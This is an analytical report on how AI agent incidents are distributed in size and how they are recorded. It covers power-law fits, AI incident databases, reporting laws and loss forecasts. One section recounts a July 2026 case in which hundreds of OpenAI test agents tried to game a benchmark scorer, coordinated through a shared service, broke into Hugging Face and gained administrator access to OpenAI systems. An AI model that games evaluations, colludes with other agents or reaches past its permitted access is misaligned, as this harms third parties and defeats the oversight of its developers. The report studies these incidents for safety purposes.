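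If most incidents are of this kind, their sizes should depend mainly on exposure, as in the city-size explanation of blackouts. Even the overly broad PocketOS token gave access to only one customer's account. The same mistake with a token for a bank's central records could do far more damage without a cascade. Narrow permissions would cap such losses, and delayed deletion would make many of them temporary interruptions.

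Replacing human approval with one automated checker may prevent many separate accidents while creating a small risk of a common-mode failure. Tired people overlook different things at different times, but a shared model can make the same mistake for everyone who uses it, and a faulty update could expose many customers at once. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

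## The July 2026 break-in by a large group of OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents exchanged messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack, whereas each agent in the deletions described earlier acted alone. The failure may have spread from agent to agent, as in a cascade, or many copies of one model may have done the same thing for the same reason.

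Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events on both companies' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers what the agents did and why. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They had an OpenAI model read most of this material, so many of their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also redact confidential details.

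### From an impossible test to a shared attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and some are probably impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all had access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there.

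| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | One agent starts the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents are posting. |
| 9 July | Agents organise joint projects to trick the test's automated scorer. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials and posts them on the board. |
| 11 July | The same agent gets data out of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others join the attack. |
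| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems, and an alert prompts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests. It tells the public the next day. |

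METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, more than the 512 in the largest laboratory group described earlier. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

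OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. The two motives are hard to separate. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. All eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The figure of 700 may understate how far the attack would have spread if the agents had kept running.

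### The damage at Hugging Face and OpenAI

According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's data sets. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that agents entered four accounts at four other services.

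Agents also caused trouble on OpenAI's own systems, and there had been earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a previous message board, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared package service. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

On 19 July, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment and moved from it to connected machines. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI's report, agents also obtained authentication tokens for services that manage the company's secrets, access rights and software builds.

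The agents' actions may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so there is no independent account of what happened on 19 July.

### Did the agents recruit one another?

For this incident, the propagation rate, r, would be the average number of additional agents that each participant directly brought into the attack. This definition makes sense only if agents joined because of what other agents did.

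There is good evidence that many did. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then quickly rose above 90 percent. Agents also gave each other orders. In a random sample of 30, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, mostly for the earlier projects to trick the scorer.

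Other facts suggest a common cause:

- **The agents were stuck on the same kind of task.** OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.
- **They had similar ideas independently.** Another message board was already active about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately.
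- **They had learned the habit in training.** Agents had been leaving each other messages during training runs since May, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this behaviour. Erasing the old messages in July did not remove the habit from the model.
- **Few joined because of an order.** Of the 100 agents that METR examined from the busiest hour, only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour.

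One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The most plausible explanation is that similar models with impossible tasks were all looking for a way to cheat, and the board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. Without the board, some agents might still have tried to get into Hugging Face, but each would have had to find its own way in.

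Calculating r from the final total would be misleading, because any large, finished cascade with a single starter gives a figure just below 1, which makes the system look critical whether or not it was. If one agent started the attack and every other participant had exactly one recruiter, then the 700 agents made 699 recruits, an average of 0.999. If only direct assignments count as recruitment, and the 25 percent share holds for all 700, then r is 0.25 and about 525 agents joined without being recruited.

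The board's early growth is more informative. The number of agents posting rose from 1 to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour, but reached only 76 in the next three. If contagion caused the first burst, r was well above 1 at first, then fell as there were fewer agents left to join. Many more agents arrived after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

Over 90 percent of the agents that METR examined took part in the attack, so it also came close to saturation. In the CASCADE model of blackouts, saturation happens above the critical point, where incident sizes do not follow a power law. With participation this high, the number of attackers depended mostly on how many agents OpenAI was running and how many of them found the board. A branching process is also a poor model of a message board, because a single post can reach every reader at once.

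### What the logs could settle

METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. Researchers could use the same logs to check what each of the 700 agents had read before its first move against Hugging Face. It would be strong evidence of contagion if most agents changed course within minutes of reading a post, while a common cause would be the better explanation if most were already looking for a way in. METR's reconstructed times are usually accurate enough for this, with a median error of about 12 seconds in its main check, although a few are hours off.

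Agents that started on 11 July found a board full of advice that wasn't there for those that started on 7 July. Analysts could also compare how quickly agents from each batch turned to Hugging Face when they had similar tasks and computing budgets. This would require transcripts from agents that never found the board, which METR's data set leaves out.

Researchers could run a more decisive test by giving agents the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without a message board, in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. If a common cause explained everything, the share of agents that attacked would be the same in every group. If there was contagion, the share should be higher with a board and should probably rise with group size. METR could not run the main research model, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, so the test would have to use a similar model.

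### One incident or 700?

The incident's size depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

| Measure | Size |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | about 17,600 |
| Hugging Face workers on which agents ran commands | 41 |
| Organisations affected (Hugging Face, OpenAI and four other services) | 6 |
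| Time | two and a half days inside Hugging Face, or about ten weeks from the first message in May to the shutdown |
| Money lost | no published figure |

The count of actions comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It attributes all of them to "an autonomous AI agent", as if only one agent had attacked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts put the number of agents at one or two, and that OpenAI accepted METR's figure. A database that measured an incident's size by the number of agents would have had to multiply its entry by several hundred in August, although the damage had not changed.

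None of these measures is a good substitute for financial loss. The reports do not include the cost of the break-in to Hugging Face or what OpenAI spent on rebuilding its systems. METR estimates that the investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing. The number of agents is an especially poor guide to harm, because one agent found the credentials and the first way into the servers, and many of the others repeated its work.

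An analyst also has to decide where the incident begins and ends. If each agent's misconduct is a separate incident, there were 700 incidents of size one, and the tail disappears. They would make up 59 percent of the total if added to the 487 events in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled. If an incident is a group of agents that communicated, there was one incident of size 700. The agents on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left behind, so a broader rule would include the earlier agents too. A rule that also counted habits learned in training would extend the incident back to May.

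Counting the break-in as one incident is better for fitting a distribution, because agents that shared a model, a type of task and a message board were not independent. The database entry for that incident could also list each agent's start time, model and known contacts, so that analysts could regroup the agents under different rules, as they do with overlapping power cuts.

### A test, not a public deployment

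The break-in happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, so it does not belong in a sample of incidents from widely deployed agents. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of similar agents at once, many with impossible tasks and enough computing budget to work for days. Customers' agents usually do different jobs for different firms and have no shared place to leave messages, so both the common cause and the contagion should be weaker among them.

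Deployed agents also have more safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software from its products made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts that OpenAI checked. These results suggest that such attacks would start much less often in public use. They don't show how far an attack would spread once it started, especially inside a company that ran thousands of agents on shared systems.

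In the same month, a single model acted against a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Because this also happened in testing, it does not belong in a sample of deployed agents either. It is evidence that a model can overstep the limits of a test, but it does not show how an attack spreads through hundreds of agents, which is what made the OpenAI case so large.

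### Why one extreme event cannot establish a distribution

Suppose we measure an incident's size by the number of agents involved, the power law starts at one agent, and the break-in, with 700 agents, is the largest incident so far. Under a power law with tail exponent alpha, the largest of n incidents has a size of roughly n^(1/alpha), so alpha is roughly ln n / ln 700. This estimate depends on how many smaller incidents there have been.

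| Agent incidents so far | Implied alpha | Mean, if the tail had no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | Infinite |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | Finite |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | Finite |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour at major AI companies, but there is no complete count. Even if n were known, it would give only a rough estimate of alpha, because the size of the largest event in a sample varies greatly by chance.

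The break-in does not establish a power law either, because a single observation cannot distinguish one from a lognormal. With 1,000 incidents, a lognormal with a median of one agent and a standard deviation of 2.1 for the natural logarithm of size would also produce about one incident of 700 agents or more. The two distributions give about the same probability at that size, but an incident 100 times as large would be about 100 times rarer under the lognormal than under the power law.

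This event also attracted attention because it was extreme. OpenAI then cut network access for research agents, removed the shared package service from the environment where they run, and expanded its monitoring, so later incidents may follow a different size distribution. To estimate the distribution before or after these changes, researchers would need to know how many incidents involved one agent, ten or a hundred. METR has asked AI companies to log such cases systematically.

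## What AI incident databases can show about severity

Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, far more than the few hundred blackouts in the North American record. But most blackout entries give a size in megawatts, while the AI databases mostly contain news reports and graded descriptions of harm. Researchers have fitted a power law to one of these AI data sets, but they measured each incident's size by its number of news reports.

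### News reports per incident in RiskNet

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched more than 680 million news items for AI incidents. Using keywords and a language model, they found 264,776 reports of specific events. They then grouped reports of the same event into 54,386 incidents. About two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of Chinese news, and most of the rest came from English-language articles.

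The average incident has 4.87 reports. About 30 percent of incidents have only one, 67 percent have between 2 and 20, and the largest has 151. Zhang and colleagues plotted the probability that an incident has more than a given number of reports, using logarithmic axes. They describe the tail as roughly straight, with an exponent of about 2.53.

The paper gives an exponent of 2.53 but doesn't specify whether it is the tail exponent, alpha, or the density exponent, which is alpha plus one. The plot suggests it is alpha, but if it is the density exponent, alpha is 1.53. The spread of the data favours the lower value. If the incidents with more than 20 reports followed a power law with an alpha of 2.53 up to the maximum of 151, the standard deviation of the whole data set could be at most about 8.6, however the smaller incidents were distributed. The actual standard deviation is 8.99, which is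 compatible with an alpha of 1.53. This check is not conclusive, because the paper gives no threshold for the fit, which may start well above 20 reports.

The paper also gives no estimation method, goodness-of-fit test or comparison with a lognormal, so the only evidence for a power law is a roughly straight plot.

The way the software groups reports into incidents probably shapes the upper end of the distribution. A pure power law with an alpha of 1.53, starting at 21 reports, would produce about 90 incidents with more than 151 reports, but the data contain none. For each report, the software finds the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by event details. A report can join a group only if the software links it to every report already in it. When both searches return the same 150 reports, no group can have more than 151 reports.

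Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that added a report to a group if it was linked to just one member. As a result, more than 260,000 reports were treated as one incident. The strict rule wrongly splits some incidents. It produced 476 groups from a test set of 351 known incidents.

The size of an incident here is the amount of coverage it received, so even a well-fitted curve would describe press attention. Zhang and colleagues interpret the largest groups as highly publicised events and warn that the counts reflect the available media. A chatbot's offensive remark could easily receive more coverage than an error that deprived thousands of people of their benefits.

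If the number of reports about an incident grew as its harm to the power k, the alpha for harm would be k times the alpha for reports. With an alpha of 1.53 for reports, the alpha for harm would also be 1.53 if k were 1. If k were 0.5, it would be 0.77, which would imply that harm has an infinite mean. RiskNet has labels for severity but no consistent measure of it, so it cannot be used to estimate k.

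### Severity grades in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the harm in incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses a 10 June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. For each of ten kinds of harm, an incident has separate grades from 0 to 5 for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm inferred from the description.

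Most of these incidents are probably not accidents involving agents. The largest category is malicious use by people, with 567 incidents, and failures and limitations of AI systems account for 314. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

The paper calculates a concentration index from all three sets of grades. It also calculates a score that rises as more incidents receive high grades, and the table shows this score for direct harm.

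| Kind of harm | Concentration index | Direct severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 0.251 |
| Property | 0.450 | 0.260 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 0.274 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 0.305 |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 0.311 |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 0.316 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

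Environmental harm is the most concentrated but has the lowest severity score. The concentration and severity rankings are almost exact opposites because the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive grades, not whether a few incidents caused most of the harm. The index would be 0.462 whether every incident had grade 1 or every incident had grade 5.

The value for environmental harm is very close to that figure because nearly all the incidents have the same grade. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has a direct environmental grade above "negligible". The paper acknowledges that a high index does not imply greater severity, but suggests that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention. The index gives no reason to pay closer attention to environmental harm.

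### Why grades cannot give a tail exponent

To estimate alpha, an analyst needs to know how many times larger one incident is than another. Suppose 100 incidents have grade 3 or higher, and 10 of them have grade 4 or higher. Alpha is 1 if the harm threshold for grade 4 is 10 times the threshold for grade 3, 0.5 if it is 100 times, and about 2.1 if it is 3 times. The same counts are therefore compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

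Grades defined by amounts of money are a partial exception. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives a five-grade scale from an expert survey, which may differ from the tracker's own. Two of its categories have numerical ranges that could help with a fit:

| Grade | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $10,000 | None or minor injuries |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
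| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5 | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths |

An analyst could roughly estimate alpha from the number of incidents in each financial band, but ten incidents in the tracker have the top grade for direct financial harm. On this scale, each would have cost at least $100 billion, ten times the usual estimate for the NotPetya attack. That is hard to believe, so either the tracker's top grade starts much lower or the language model graded some incidents too highly.

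The scale for physical harm doesn't distinguish between sizes in most of the tail. An accident with 200 casualties and a disaster with 200,000 would both get grade 4. Most of the other categories have only verbal descriptions, such as "systemic discrimination", which don't show how many times larger one incident is than another.

Misgraded incidents can also outnumber the few that belong in the top grade. Mylius, who developed the tool, estimated from spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that about 20 percent of incidents had a grade one or two points away from a human's. On the financial scale, the error could be a factor of 100 or 10,000. If the tool wrongly gave the top grade to even 0.7 percent of the 1,498 incidents, that would account for all ten incidents with that grade. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about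 as well as two experts agree with each other, but even disagreement between experts would matter when so few incidents determine the result.

The lower end of the scale is also hard to use. Grade 1, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being graded, so many of the 1,166 incidents with grade 1 for direct financial harm may have involved no loss at all. Human reviewers checked an older set of grades in the AI Incident Database, but it covers only 99 incidents. Its definition of "minor" harm includes damage that nearly occurred, so a near miss and a real loss can have the same grade.

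The MIT export also has fields for the number of people affected. Fitting those numbers would be a better test of the power law, if enough incidents have them. The analyst would still need to know which incidents never entered the database.

### How incidents enter the databases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions for an incident to appear in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

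Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is likely to meet all six conditions, but slow or widely spread harm often fails one of them. For instance, a credit-scoring model might penalise people in certain postcodes for years without any journalist noticing.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely mainly on news, but they collect and group it differently.

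| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Source | Articles and other documents that volunteers submit | Clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| Harm that nearly happened | Included among incidents | Listed separately as hazards |
| Grouping | Editors sometimes combine several events in one entry | Articles more than four days apart may become separate entries |

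Only 123 named volunteers made 84 percent of the submissions to the AI Incident Database, so its coverage depends partly on what these people read. The OECD monitor covers more news, but its four-day window can turn a long-running story into several incidents. Large incidents are more likely to stay in the news for weeks, so this rule could split incidents in the tail more often than smaller ones.

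Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases on 2025 cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries that summarised many instances, and a power-law fit could treat each of those entries as a single very large incident.

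### How selective reporting changes the exponent

Suppose the true sizes of incidents follow a power law, so their probability density is proportional to x^(−alpha − 1). Larger incidents are more likely to enter the database, and the chance of being recorded grows as x^b until it reaches 100 percent. The density of recorded sizes is then proportional to

x^(−alpha − 1) × x^b = x^(−(alpha − b) − 1).

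This is a power law with a tail exponent of alpha − b. A true alpha of 1.5 would be measured as 1.0 if b is 0.5.

For example, suppose there are a million incidents above the threshold, the true alpha is 1.5, b is 0.5, and an incident at the threshold has a 1 percent chance of being recorded. The database then records nearly every incident more than 10,000 times the threshold.

| Size, in multiples of the threshold | Expected incidents above it | Expected recorded incidents | Share recorded |
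|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 31,600 | 1,500 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 14.5 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The recorded counts fall by about a factor of ten at each step, as they would with an alpha of 1. Above 10,000 times the threshold, the recorded tail has the true alpha of 1.5, but only one incident is expected there, which is too few to estimate alpha. An analyst who fitted the recorded incidents would conclude that alpha was at or near 1, where the mean becomes infinite. The true mean is three times the threshold, while the recorded incidents average about 11 times. Extending the recorded line would also overestimate the number of incidents above a million times the threshold by a factor of 15.

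A modest bias at each stage can produce a large one overall. An incident has to pass through all six stages that Mengesha and colleagues describe, so if the stages are independent, the probabilities of passing them multiply and the exponents add. If the chance of passing each stage grew only as size to the power of 0.1, b would be 0.6.

If companies were more likely to conceal their largest losses, b would instead be negative and the tail would look lighter than it is. If the chance of being recorded did not depend on size, a database could miss 99 percent of incidents without changing alpha.

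To measure b, researchers could take a company's complete incident log and check which entries reached the public databases. They could also estimate coverage at each size by checking how many incidents of that size appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. This method assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, but Mengesha and colleagues think they use many of the same sources, which would make both look more complete than they are.

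### A database that could answer the question

The most important requirement is a fixed reporting threshold. For example, companies might have to report every agent incident that cost at least $100,000 or affected at least 1,000 people. If they complied, b would be close to zero above that size. The blackout rules were similar, with a main threshold of 300 MW. If alpha is near 1, a hundred incidents above the threshold would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1. Telling a power law from a lognormal would take more incidents.

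The threshold for reporting an incident also has to be clear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

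Near misses are worth collecting, but in a separate series. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A voluntary reporting system for US aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because it removes names and is run by an agency that does not regulate airlines. But the number of such reports depends on how willing people are to write them.

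Each entry should give raw magnitudes, such as dollars lost, people affected, records deleted and hours of disruption. OECD's *Name it to tame it* notes that financial loss and the number of people affected may be quantifiable, while reputational harm is harder to measure. Analysts can assign severity grades from raw figures later, but they can't recover the figures if an entry gives only a grade. Unknown sizes should be left blank so that they aren't recorded as zero, as the size of the largest western blackout was.

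Many of these numbers could come from agents' own activity logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and companies using agents keep such logs for investigators. Public databases usually lack these logs because they can contain sensitive information. An investigator with the logs could count the records that an agent changed, but would still need the victim to report the financial cost.

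The database also needs a measure of total use, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out each month. Researchers can estimate alpha without it, but they need it to estimate the rate of incidents. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful response fell from 60 to about 33 percent. These rough estimates apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show how the number of incidents can rise while each use becomes safer.

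*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count repeated and widespread failures as an unsolved problem. A practical solution would be to create one entry for each affected organisation and link the entries that share a cause. Analysts could then fit the data with linked entries combined and again with them separate, and check whether alpha changes.

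The largest entries need later correction. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the number of people harmed may be hard to assess when a company first reports an incident, and suggest that such details could come later. An auditor could recheck the largest incidents after one year and again after three, keeping the earlier figures to show how much the estimates changed.

Analysts should not remove large incidents merely because they look like outliers. If the distribution has a heavy tail, these incidents contain much of the information about that tail. An implausible figure is a reason to check the entry, but the incident should stay in the data unless the check shows that it did not happen.

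### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report incidents, but lawmakers did not design either reporting system for estimating the distribution of incident sizes.

| | EU serious-incident rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A small number of frontier AI developers |
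| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft or alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Deadline | For high-risk systems, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
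| Events without realised harm | Mostly excluded | Included only for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Duty to publish the reports | None | None |

Neither law sets a general threshold in dollars or people. Companies may interpret "serious harm to property" differently, so the smallest incident each one reports could vary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, originally set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced them with California's definition. The original thresholds were clearer, but so high that few incidents would have reached them.

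The EU rules are the closer match to the database described above. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template is meant to quantify harm and lets companies add findings in later reports. But the reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine them. A 2026 amendment may reduce this problem. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious incident reports about them.

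The same amendment delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before those dates.

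The July 2026 break-in exposed uncertainty about the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report it, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. The break-in may not be reportable under SB 53, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the clause on deception excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

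Ordinary agent accidents are even less likely to appear in the reports. If a coding agent deleted a small firm's bookings, the incident would probably not be reportable under either law. Even if every company complied, regulators would have a record of some of the worst incidents but almost none of the smaller ones. They also would not know how many tasks agents had carried out, and outside researchers would have no right to see the reports.

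## Forecasting the largest agent incidents: a worked example

No public record of agent incidents has the fixed threshold and dollar losses that a forecast needs, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose that agents cause 200 incidents a year that each cost more than $100,000, that the incidents happen independently, and that their costs follow a power law with no upper limit. How often will one cost more than $100 million?

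### From 200 incidents to the largest one

Since $100 million is 1,000 times the threshold, the expected number of incidents above it each year is 200 × 1,000^(−alpha). If alpha is 1, that is 0.2, or one every five years on average. The chance of at least one in any period is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the number expected in that period. That chance is 18 percent for one year and 86 percent for ten.

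| Curve | Expected per year above $1 million | Above $10 million | Above $100 million | Average wait for one above $100 million | Chance of one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha = 0.8 | 32 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 years | over 99% |
| Power law, alpha = 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 years | 86% |
| Power law, alpha = 1.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 160 years | 6% |
| Wide lognormal | 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 46 years | 20% |
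| Narrow lognormal | 20 | 0.2 | 0.00016 | 6,200 years | 0.2% |

Both lognormals match the power law with an alpha of 1 for most incidents, with 180 a year between $100,000 and $1 million and 20 a year above that. The narrow one has a median of $100,000 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for the natural logarithm of cost. The wide one has a median of $1,000 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so most of its incidents are too small to count. The wide one predicts over 100 times as many incidents above $100 million as the narrow one, and more than the power law with an alpha of 1.5. Knowing that costs are lognormal would therefore not be enough to forecast the largest incidents.

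### What 50 incidents can exclude

Suppose only 50 of the first year's incidents have reliable cost figures, and the fitted alpha is 1. The standard error is about alpha divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.14, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.28. The forecast for incidents costing more than $100 million then ranges from 1.4 a year, or one every nine months, to 0.03 a year, or one every 34 years. Reliable figures for all 200 incidents would narrow the range to between 0.08 and 0.5 a year.

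The 50 incidents are strong evidence against an alpha of 1.5, which would produce an estimate of 1 or lower in only about 1 in 1,000 samples. They can't exclude an alpha of 0.8, which would produce an estimate of 1 or higher in about 7 percent of samples. They also can't exclude the narrow lognormal, because its predictions differ most from the power law's above $10 million, and 61 percent of 50-incident samples from the power law would contain no incident that large.

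Uncertainty about alpha also raises the forecast, because lowering alpha by 0.14 adds more predicted large incidents than raising it by 0.14 removes. Averaging the forecast over all plausible values of alpha gives about 0.32 incidents a year instead of 0.2. Selective reporting adds a further error, which collecting more incidents in the same way would not reduce.

### Growth, permissions and new capabilities

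If the number of incidents doubles and alpha stays the same, the expected number above any given size doubles too. The typical size of the year's largest incident grows by a factor of 2^(1/alpha), which is 2.4 when alpha is 0.8, 2 when it is 1, and 1.6 when it is 1.5.

A change in alpha can matter more than doubling the number of incidents. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.8 quadruples the expected number of incidents above $100 million and multiplies the expected number above $1 billion by more than six.

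The upper limit on losses can also change. If agents' permissions made any loss above $50 million impossible, the expected number of incidents above $100 million would be zero. Raising the limit to $500 million would increase that number to 0.16 a year with an alpha of 1. The smaller incidents would look almost the same, so a forecaster would have to check the permissions to notice the change.

Trout and colleagues see signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses per incident are rising. If use grew fourfold and the rate per use halved, the number of incidents would still double. They also report that models with their safeguards disabled or circumvented have found and exploited unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An agent with that ability might reach systems it has no permission to use, which would raise the upper limit on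 losses without making everyday errors more common.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a toy model in which losses are zero until a randomly varying quantity, such as the computing power available to a system, passes a critical value, after which they can be very large. Data gathered below the critical value would contain no information about these losses. But the paper's argument that these losses have a power-law tail is inconsistent, because one step requires the quantity to approach the critical value as losses grow and another requires it to move further away.

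### Why forecast thresholds instead of averages

Average yearly losses are unstable, like average blackout sizes, and depend heavily on the assumed upper limit. With alpha at 0.8 and a limit of $10 billion per incident, the expected yearly total is about $720 million. Raising the limit to $1 trillion increases the total to $1.9 billion, but the expected number of incidents above $100 million barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.80. The estimated chance of exceeding a given threshold is therefore much less sensitive than the expected total to a guess about the worst possible case.

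The forecast has to specify whether the threshold applies to one incident or a year's total. With alpha at 1, the typical yearly total would be about $140 million, so most years would pass $100 million, but only 18 percent would have a single incident that large. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, while estimates of cybercrime usually cover a whole year.

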